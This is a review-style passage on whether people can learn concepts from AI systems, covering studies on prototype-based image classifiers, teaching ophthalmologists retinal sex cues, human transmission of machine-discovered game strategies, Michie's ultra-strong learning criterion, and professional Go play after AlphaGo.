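If examples teach something that a description leaves out, people who get examples should make better predictions than people who get only the description. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested this with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, instead of people. For each of 1,000 features, they picked pairs of photographs that had very similar overall representations in the network but activated the feature to sharply different degrees. Matching by general appearance helps little with such pairs, so the test is harder than the one Borowski and colleagues used.

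They repeated the test with two networks and four collections of images, two of birds, one of cars and one of assorted objects. The averages over these eight combinations are

| What GPT-5.6-Terra received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A written description | 63.6% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.8% |
| The same, plus altered photographs | 67.5% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 71.7% |
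| All three kinds of photograph | 72.7% |

GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the descriptions from strongly activating photographs, but it still did about three points better with the photographs than with the descriptions. This small difference fits the view that descriptions leave out some of what a feature responds to.

Gu and colleagues alter a photograph by taking the network's activations for it, raising or lowering one feature, and using a second network to turn the result back into an image. If a bird's spots become denser and nothing else changes, the feature probably relates to spot density. In effect, this produces near-misses automatically, without anyone having to know the concept's boundary in advance.

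Near-misses added only about one point here, although in theory they should be very informative. Ordinary weak examples, which nobody had to construct, added about five points. For one network on the assorted objects, adding near-misses to strong examples alone lowered the score from 74.7% to 71.4%. Perhaps the reconstructed images were too imperfect, or GPT-5.6-Terra was bad at spotting small differences. People might learn more from near-misses than it did.

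### Networks that compare an image with stored patches

All the methods described so far try to explain a network after it has been trained. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) instead introduced a classifier that stores small patches of training photographs, called prototypes, and classifies a new photograph by comparing it with them.

1. The network divides the photograph into a grid of patches and computes a list of numbers for each.
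2. It compares every patch with every stored prototype. If the squared distance between their lists is d², the similarity is ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the most similar patch.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights learned in training and adds them up for each category. The category with the highest total wins.

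Suppose a bird classifier has two prototypes for cardinals and two for tanagers, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. In a new photograph, the best matches for the cardinal prototypes have squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5, which give similarities of 2.4 and 1.1. The best matches for the tanager prototypes have squared distances of 0.4 and 1, which give similarities of 1.3 and 0.7. The classifier chooses cardinal because its total similarity is 3.5, compared with 1.9 for tanager (summed before rounding).

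A user can see each matched pair of patches and all the arithmetic that leads to the decision. But the distance in step 2 is between two lists of numbers, while the user sees two pictures. If both pictures show a bird's head, the user will naturally assume that the network matched the shape of the beak, when it may have matched the colour or something in the background.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that the similarity a network computes between images can differ greatly from the similarity people see. When they added noise too faint for a person to notice, the network matched a prototype to an unrelated part of the photograph. In another test, they trained a network on photographs in which JPEG compression was correlated with certain species. The network's similarity scores came to depend on the compression, which people can barely see.

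The HIVE study, by Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), used ordinary photographs instead of deliberate attacks and asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. Participants' ratings often differed from the network's. Seeing a resemblance between two patches also did not let them reliably tell the network's correct classifications from its mistakes, and the explanations made them inclined to trust both.

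Later researchers tried several fixes. Nauta and colleagues (2021) altered the colour, shape or texture of a patch and measured how much its similarity to the prototype changed, to show the user which property mattered. In 2023 another group led by Nauta trained a network, PIP-Net, on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph and required matching places in the two copies to get the same prototypes. This discourages the network from relying on details that the alterations destroy, such as compression marks. Ma and colleagues (2023) let several patches represent each prototype, because a user who sees five red crests of different shapes is less likely to think that the prototype depends on shape.

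The first and last of these give the learner some indication of which details are irrelevant, which a single example does not. PIP-Net changes the network's measure of similarity instead of explaining it, but only for the kinds of alteration its developers thought of.

### Teaching people to sort images themselves

In these experiments, people only had to use a concept to predict or judge a network. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, came closer to ordinary teaching. Their program shows a learner labelled images of categories that are hard to tell apart, and highlights the parts of each image responsible for the label. It models how the learner takes in both the labels and the highlights. On average, people who learned this way classified new images better than people taught by earlier methods.

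Highlighting partly solves the problem of pointing at a rabbit. It rules out everything outside the highlighted part, but the learner still can't tell whether that part's colour or texture matters. The categories in this study also had correct labels from the start, so Mac Aodha and colleagues used a machine to teach people something other people already knew.

In some areas of medicine, experts have no categories yet. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, a program sorted cross-section scans of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, into clusters without using clinical labels. The scans came from patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Two teams, each of a senior and a junior eye specialist, then looked at ten random scans from each cluster and tried to work out what the scans had in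 common. They could compare them with scans from other clusters at the same stage of the disease, so the task was a little like one of Bongard's puzzles.

The specialists had to name up to three shared features per cluster in clinical terms. This is a sensible way to find which clusters match known signs of disease, and it could split one recognised stage into several types. But a cluster based on something with no clinical name would get a vague or wrong description. A better test of learning would be to give the specialists new scans and ask which cluster each belongs to, which they could do without naming any features.

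### Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

The clearest case of people using a vision network to learn something experts had no criteria for also involves the eye. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Ophthalmologists take such photographs routinely but know of no way to tell sex from them. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians trained a model on 84,743 photographs with software that requires no programming. The model was right for 86.5% of patients in the same collection and 78.6% in a set of 252 photographs from an eye clinic elsewhere.

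In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues tried to turn this ability into knowledge for doctors. They trained their own network, looked at visualisations of which parts of the photographs influenced its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. When they measured these on a new set of photographs, nine were significant, and five of those nine remained significant on another set. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper retina on the temple side. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in male eyes.

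Finally, they trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise these features. Before training, the ophthalmologists were no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph, and no better than a group of people without medical expertise. Afterwards they did significantly better.

In some ways this is better evidence than the chess study. Answers are scored against the patient's recorded sex, not against the network's output. The ophthalmologists also began with no ability to do the task, whereas the grandmasters already found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves. And the ophthalmologists had to apply what they had learned to photographs, which requires more than predicting how a unit will respond.

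The doctors learned something less exotic than the judgement behind move 37, though. Any ophthalmologist understands "longer vessels" and "a darker area around the optic disc", and only their connection with sex was new. Schut and colleagues would count a new connection between old ideas as a machine-unique concept, but this one didn't need a new word, and the doctors didn't have to extract it from examples. People had also done much of the work of finding it. The researchers used the visualisations to decide where to look and then guessed what was there, and nine of their 14 guesses failed one check or the other.

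The doctors and the networks may not use the same signs. The model that the clinicians trained without programming was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes in photographs from the eye clinic, but for only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The clinicians suggest that the fovea matters to the model's answers, whereas the five confirmed differences concern the vessels and the optic disc, which lie away from the fovea. The two networks may work differently, and disease could spoil a photograph in more than one place. Still, a doctor could become quite good at this task using signs that contribute little to the network's accuracy, and so learn to use a concept without being able to predict the model.

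Delavari and colleagues chose patients' sex because it made a clean test, although identifying it from a photograph has no practical value when a doctor can see the patient. In a later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how diabetes damages the retinas of men and women. They used 2,967 photographs and matched the two groups for age, ethnicity and severity of the disease, among other things. Without this matching, if the men were older, for example, a network might use signs of age to distinguish the groups, and these could be mistaken for differences between the sexes.

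Another comparison would show how much the network contributes to the teaching. Hospitals already record their patients' sex, so ophthalmologists could practise on labelled photographs without a list of features, guessing the sex and then seeing the answer. If they learned as much that way, the network's main contribution would have been to show that the photographs contain information about sex.

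## Strategies people have learned from machines, in experiments and in professional Go

Delavari and colleagues turned their network's signs into a list of features, then taught ophthalmologists to recognise them. In a game, people can also learn by watching a program play, without any explanation. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn a strategy this way and pass it on to others who never saw the program.

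### A strategy that outlasted the machines

In one experiment, 1,155 people recruited online played on "reward networks", each with 12 nodes and 30 links. Each link is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. A player makes ten moves and sees only the links that leave the nodes visited so far. Players can reach the 400-point links only by accepting at least three losses of 50. A player who avoids losses can earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepts three losses at the start can earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. Nobody told the players this, and the networks kept changing, so memorising a route didn't help.

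The machine players were small neural networks that the researchers trained by trial and error on 1,000 reward networks. Like the people, they saw only the next links, and they did no explicit planning. They first learned to avoid losses and then found the better strategy, within about five minutes.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one as a demonstrator. The player watched the demonstrator's moves on four networks, repeated them, and tried each network alone. The player then solved four more networks, and the next generation learned from recordings of those moves. Players knew a demonstrator might be a machine, but not which ones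 were.

Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the better strategy and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines. Nine of these populations kept the strategy in every later generation and six lost it. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having kept it if its best player scored above 2,000, so these counts don't show how many of the eight players used it. Average scores better indicate how widely it was used. Across the four later generations, people in mixed populations earned an average of 309 points more per network than people in human-only ones. The advantage was 405 points in the generation that could learn directly from machines and 229 in the last, three generations later.

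The strategy lasted partly because learners could choose whom to watch, and about 87% of them picked the highest-scoring demonstrator. Suppose only one of eight players has the strategy, and a learner who watches that player learns it half the time. Each learner has a 5/8 chance of seeing that player among the five candidates, and so a 5/16 chance of learning the strategy. The chance that all eight learners miss it in a single generation is (11/16)⁸, or about 5%. If learners who watch that player learn it only one time in five, that chance rises to 34%. A group can therefore keep a strategy that most of its members fail to learn, but only for a while if the strategy is very hard to learn.

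### Learning without words

The players also wrote down how they approached the task, but the next generation did not see these notes. Three annotators, who did not know which population a note came from, marked whether it mentioned accepting losses on purpose. The study's preprint, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), reports their agreement as 0.92, where 1 is perfect. In the later generations of the mixed populations, roughly 30 to 50% of people mentioned accepting losses. In the human-only populations almost nobody did, except in the one where a player had discovered the strategy. Many learners had therefore seen only moves and put the strategy into words themselves.

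This strategy is easy to put into words, though. It is to take small losses early to reach big rewards later, an idea familiar to anyone who has paid for a training course. People were just disinclined to try it here. The odds that they took a path with three losses were only about 0.3 times the odds for random play. In Bayesian terms, they gave the strategy a low but nonzero prior probability, and a few demonstrations were enough to make it more probable. Each demonstration also showed the reason for the strategy, because the learner could see the 400s arrive after the losses. The grandmasters were shown less of the reason for a move. At the end of AlphaZero's line after 21.Qd2, White has lost material, and the player has to take it on trust that White is better.

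Some learners may also have followed a simpler rule than the one they seemed to have understood. Brinkmann and colleagues removed every network on which "always take a −50 link if there is one" did worse than avoiding losses, about 9% of those they had generated. On the remaining networks, a person could benefit from that rule without knowing why it worked. The annotators would presumably have counted "go for the losses" as stating the strategy.

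For concepts that are hard to put into words, the experiment suggests only that a teacher need not supply the words if the learner can recover the idea from the moves. The pilot experiments are more relevant to harder concepts, because people could not learn strategies that required a long and precise sequence of moves well enough to pass them on. They found simple strategies without machines. Brinkmann and colleagues had to design a task between these extremes, so their result shows that such strategies can exist but not how common they are outside the laboratory. They place AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, among the unlearnable cases because biologists use its predictions without having gained new intuitions from it.

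The same researchers quantified the argument with a simulation of 20 generations of 20 agents, with five machine agents added near the start. A human agent makes 10 attempts and tries the better strategy in 1% of them, while a machine agent makes at least 1,000 attempts and, in the unbiased version, tries it in half of them. If each such try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a human agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering the strategy. The chance that at least one agent discovers it is 4% among 400 human agents and 92% among five machine agents.

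Whether the strategy then lasts depends on how reliably agents learn it from one another and whether they can tell who is doing well. If rewards are very noisy, it disappears. These results follow fairly directly from the assumptions, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it. But noise does matter in real games, because a Go player who tries a better opening move may well lose for some other reason.

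### Michie's criterion

People may learn from a machine's lesson, but no more than they would from studying the data on their own. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, which *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes. A weak learner gets better at its task with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner's output must make people perform better on new cases than they would after studying the same data on their own.

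Ai and colleagues write the effect of a machine's explanations as

E = (average score of people who study the machine's output) − (average score of people who study the examples alone)

where the two groups are separate random samples from the same population and both take a test on new cases without any help. If people who study examples alone get 60% right and people with explanations get 72%, the effect is 12 percentage points. A negative effect means that the explanations did harm. The grandmaster study compared the same four people before and after a lesson, so it did not measure this.

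Much of the work on the criterion uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces short programs of logical rules. Ai and colleagues credit Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018, when they showed people the learned rules themselves in a task about relations. In 2021 Ai, Muggleton and colleagues turned learned rules into pictures and text that taught a winning strategy for a small game, the Island Game. In 2023 they used a sequence of explanations to help people rediscover merge sort, a method that sorts a list by splitting it, sorting the parts and merging them.

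Explanations did not always help. Ai and colleagues write that they become counterproductive when absorbing them takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone can see that two crosses in a row need blocking, so reading a paragraph about it would only slow the player down. By this reasoning, explanations should be more useful for machine-unique concepts than for easy puzzles, since people can't easily find those concepts on their own. But people must still be able to follow the explanation, and the experiments used rules short enough to write out.

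In the 2021 and 2023 experiments, experts prepared templates for turning the rules into text. To test whether language models could do this work, Ai and colleagues built a system in which some models interpret the learned rules, others write explanations, and others score the results. They then ran a fault-finding trial in which participants saw a circuit with exactly one broken gate and had to choose the most informative first test. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four yields 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields 0.54 bits. After training on circuits, participants also had to apply the idea to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list.

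Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also received explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. The trial could easily have missed a small benefit, since groups of 40 and 62 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations. The language models were DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

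Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those given the experts' explanations scored higher on circuits than both other groups. The difference was large, about one standard deviation, but Ai and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis after finding nothing in the planned one. They also divided people by reading time and analyzed the difficult problems separately. With so many comparisons, one would expect a few results just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

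The language models that judged the model-written explanations had rated them highly. Ai and colleagues conclude that such ratings do not predict what people learn, and the trial supports this to the extent that the highly rated explanations brought no measurable benefit. The judges' comparison with expert-written text used templates from the Island Game and merge sort studies. For circuits, the judges had the experts' short explanations only as reference answers, so the trial does not show that they preferred the worse of two lessons. Still, the result is a further reason to check findings on people when using language models in place of human learners.

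### Demonstrations with tests and feedback

A written explanation or a recorded game cannot adapt to a learner who has misunderstood it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a program that tests the learner and chooses its next example based on the results, much as Zhu and colleagues had suggested.

In one of the two tasks, a robot delivers a package across a grid. It loses 1 point for every move and 3 for crossing a patch of mud, but the learner does not know the penalty for mud. The program first shows the robot taking two extra moves to avoid mud, so the penalty must be at least 2. It then shows the robot going straight through mud when avoiding it would take four extra moves, so the penalty is at most 4. The two demonstrations bracket the penalty much as stones 636 and 637 bracket the threshold for "heavy enough".

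The program keeps many weighted guesses about what the learner currently believes. Suppose it starts with three equally weighted guesses, that the learner thinks the penalty for crossing mud is 1, 3 or 5. After the first demonstration, the program lowers the weight of "1", because a robot with that penalty would have walked through the mud. The learner then predicts the robot's path on a new grid. If the learner predicts a detour of four moves, only "5" fits, and the program chooses an example that shows the penalty is lower than 5. It lowers the weights of unlikely guesses instead of discarding them, because people forget things and miss the point of demonstrations.

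Lee and colleagues split 204 people evenly among three kinds of lesson. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three. Afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's path on six new grids. Their score was regret, the reward for the best path minus the reward for the path they chose, so lower is better.

| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
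| Demonstrations, with tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra demonstrations and repeated tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full method therefore reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, a statistically significant difference. The middle row does not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear how much the extra demonstrations and repeated tests add to simple correction. Most of the gain came from the harder of the two tasks, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. On the easier task, it fell from about 0.22 to 0.15, as inferred from the published averages. People in the three groups rated their own understanding about equally, so those who had learned more did not notice that they had.

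Lee and colleagues told the learners in advance which features mattered to the robot, so the learners only had to work out how much each one counted. The program had the exact weight of each feature, so it could calculate which demonstration would correct a given mistake. A researcher with a concept vector has no such list of features to give a chess player. But AlphaZero can supply the right move in any position, so a researcher could test players and correct them immediately without knowing exactly what the concept is.

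The Game of Hidden Rules would suit an experiment on teaching people what a machine has learned. A player sorts nine coloured shapes into four buckets and has to infer the hidden rule from whether the game accepts each move. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to learn such rules and analysed records of human players, some of whom had received suggestions from a simulated assistant. They used the human records only to detect who had received help, and they describe no test of whether people learn a rule faster from the trained agents. In the most successful condition, their method classified 29 of 31 sequences of moves correctly, but 28 of the 31 came from assisted players, so always answering "assisted" would have been right 28 times.

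### The quality of professional play after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a much longer record. Archives hold the moves of most of the important games from recent decades, and professionals are not allowed to use programs during a match. A strong program can score any recorded move by how much that move lowers the player's chance of winning.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo and looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of a move is

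100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo expects its own choice to win 55% of the time and the player's move to win 52%, the move scores 97. The researchers allowed for differences between players, so that a change in who was playing would not look like a change in how well people play. Quality rose little between 1950 and 2016, then increased sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of superhuman programs.

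Their second measure is novelty. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the archive, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence appears at move 10 therefore scores 50. As the archive grows, new sequences become harder to find, so the score should gradually fall. It did for decades, but jumped after the superhuman programs arrived.

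Shin and colleagues then compared the first new move of each game with all other moves. The table shows average move quality relative to the other moves in the earlier period, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Leaving the known path used to lower a player's win rate by about 0.6 points compared with other moves, and now lowers it by about 0.1. If each ordinary move improves by 0.6 points, simple addition over a player's 30 moves in the first 60 gives an 18-point advantage against an opponent who has not improved. The real advantage between people would be smaller, because KataGo's win rates are based on very strong play for the rest of the game.

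By this measure, novelty can account for only a little of the improvement, although the study's title presents it as the route to better play. If each game has one new move among its first 60, those moves contribute 1.11/60 ≈ 0.02 points, or about 3% of the average rise of about 0.61. This may understate the role of novelty, because the comparison counts every move after the first new one as ordinary, even though those moves also belong to a sequence nobody had played before. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

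*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a rise of similar size in 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals, taken from 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019. That is exactly 30 moves per game, so the data presumably cover only the opening. Before an open program was available, the average move was 2.47 percentage points of win probability worse than the program's best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%, and players chose the program's preferred move more often.

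Players improved mostly by making fewer serious errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that lose at least 10 points, and by making their worst error less severe. This suggests that they learned to avoid certain moves, some of which may have been standard for generations. Players of every skill level improved, and younger players improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues attribute the age difference to young players' openness to the programs and skill in using them, though young professionals may also spend more time studying.

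### Published games and open programs

AlphaGo's games were available from March 2016, but professionals could not query the program and could only try to work out the reasons for its moves. Open programs such as Leela Zero, released in October 2017, let players set up any position, try any move and see the program's reply and estimated chance of winning.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), used this delay to separate the two ways of learning. The researchers used Leela Zero to score 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The average gap between the players' moves and the program's fell only very slightly after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, but it fell much further once the open programs came out, mainly in the first 50 moves. A peer-reviewed version appeared a year later as *Human Learning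 from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021). *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a similar pattern in replays of human games from the past 300 years. An algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the human player more and more often over that period, with a steep increase from 2017, when such an algorithm became public.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned once they could observe the program's reasoning. But the programs display moves and numbers without giving reasons, so a simpler description is that players could now test their own ideas. A player who wants to know why a natural move is bad can play it and see the refutation, then shift one stone and try again. Schut and colleagues proposed much the same for grandmasters studying with AlphaZero. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that such feedback should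 help.

The timing fits this account but does not prove it. Nineteen months passed between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, and players may have needed that long to absorb what they had seen. The open programs also provided as many new games as anyone wanted, so players might have learned from the larger supply of examples alone, without asking the program about positions. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving one group of players a large collection of a program's games and another group the program itself, for the same number of hours.

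*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players' decisions that also summarises the research on Go, reports that Shin and colleagues found no significant improvement among Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the open programs, while their peers with access did improve. This helps answer the first objection, because a slow effect of AlphaGo's published games should also have reached the soldiers over the same 19 months, if they could study those games. But military service probably also left the soldiers less time to practise, and in a small group, a lack of significant improvement is weak evidence that nobody improved.

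### Concepts and memorised openings

A player can improve in the opening by memorising the program's moves. But the player has not learned a concept in the sense used by Schut and colleagues, because the memorised moves would not help in a position the player had not studied.

Shin and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out memorisation in several ways. They first removed all moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had also improved. But memorisation alone could produce the same result. Suppose a player used to make two mistakes in every game, one losing 10 points and the other losing 2. The average loss from moves that differ from KataGo's is 6 points. If the player memorises the right answer to the first position, that move is excluded and the average falls to 2, although the player handles the second position no better than before.

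Another test uses later moves, because 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21, so a player can hardly have memorised the answer for the whole board. Shin and colleagues still found improvement in moves 21 to 50, and in moves played just after an opponent had left KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence should run out.

These results are stronger, but Go players memorise more than whole boards. They also learn standard sequences for a single corner, called joseki, and four familiar corners can easily combine into a position nobody has seen before. A player who had learned new joseki from a program could therefore make better moves after move 20 without any new understanding of the game as a whole. Such a player could also respond better to an opponent's departures without that understanding, since players who study with a program also look up how to answer common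 mistakes.

To test whether players had copied new moves from programs, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the archive, dated just before the superhuman era. If players had been repeating those games, fewer of their moves would now have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed. At 60 moves per game, though, the added moves cover about 10,000 games and may well miss most of the lines that professionals explored in private. In another check, novelty also rose among first new moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

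Memorizing whole openings is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Players may still have memorized many small sequences, and probably nobody plays purely from memory or purely from understanding. Even a player who knows a hundred joseki has to judge which one suits the rest of the board, and a new concept may affect that judgement.

### Other changes after 2016

A before-and-after record also includes everything else that changed around the same time. Lee Sedol's defeat drew a lot of attention to Go, which may have led players to work harder. Players who used programs illegally during matches would also appear to have improved. In their 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues applied their measure to a professional match in which a player had cheated with a program, and it detected the cheating. They also note that reports of cheating increased when matches moved online during the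 pandemic. That increase can't explain the start of the improvement, which already appears in Choi and colleagues' data ending in 2019, but it could have inflated the figures for 2020 and 2021.

A better comparison would use groups that gained access to computers at different times. Choi and colleagues describe such a study of chess by Gaessler and Piezunka. Western European players had chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players had them only from 1989. Weaker players and those who had lacked training partners benefited most. The computers were still weaker than the best players, so champions could practice against them but learn little from them. The Korean soldiers are the closest equivalent for superhuman Go programs.

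A separate problem with the scoring is that professionals study with programs and another program then scores their moves. If the programs share a preference for an opening that is no better than the alternatives, players who copy it will score higher without playing better. This is probably a minor part of the effect, since the programs are so much stronger than people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human Elo rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. But the improvements are around half a point to a point of win rate per move, so even a small shared bias could account for some of them.

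Even if open programs caused the whole improvement, the record does not identify a concept that players learned. It has no counterpart to AlphaZero's concept vectors, and an average over millions of moves could combine new ideas with memorised corner sequences and a few abandoned bad habits. To look for a single concept, a researcher could extract one from an open Go program and find two sets of positions in the archive with the same stones in one corner. The concept would favour an unusual move in the first set and the traditional move in the second. After 2017, players who had only memorised the corner would start to play the unusual move in both sets, while players who had learned the concept would play it only in the first. *Opening strategies* counts 31,559 human games by 1,852 players between 2016 and 2024, which may be enough to find such positions for common corner patterns, though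 perhaps not for rare ones.
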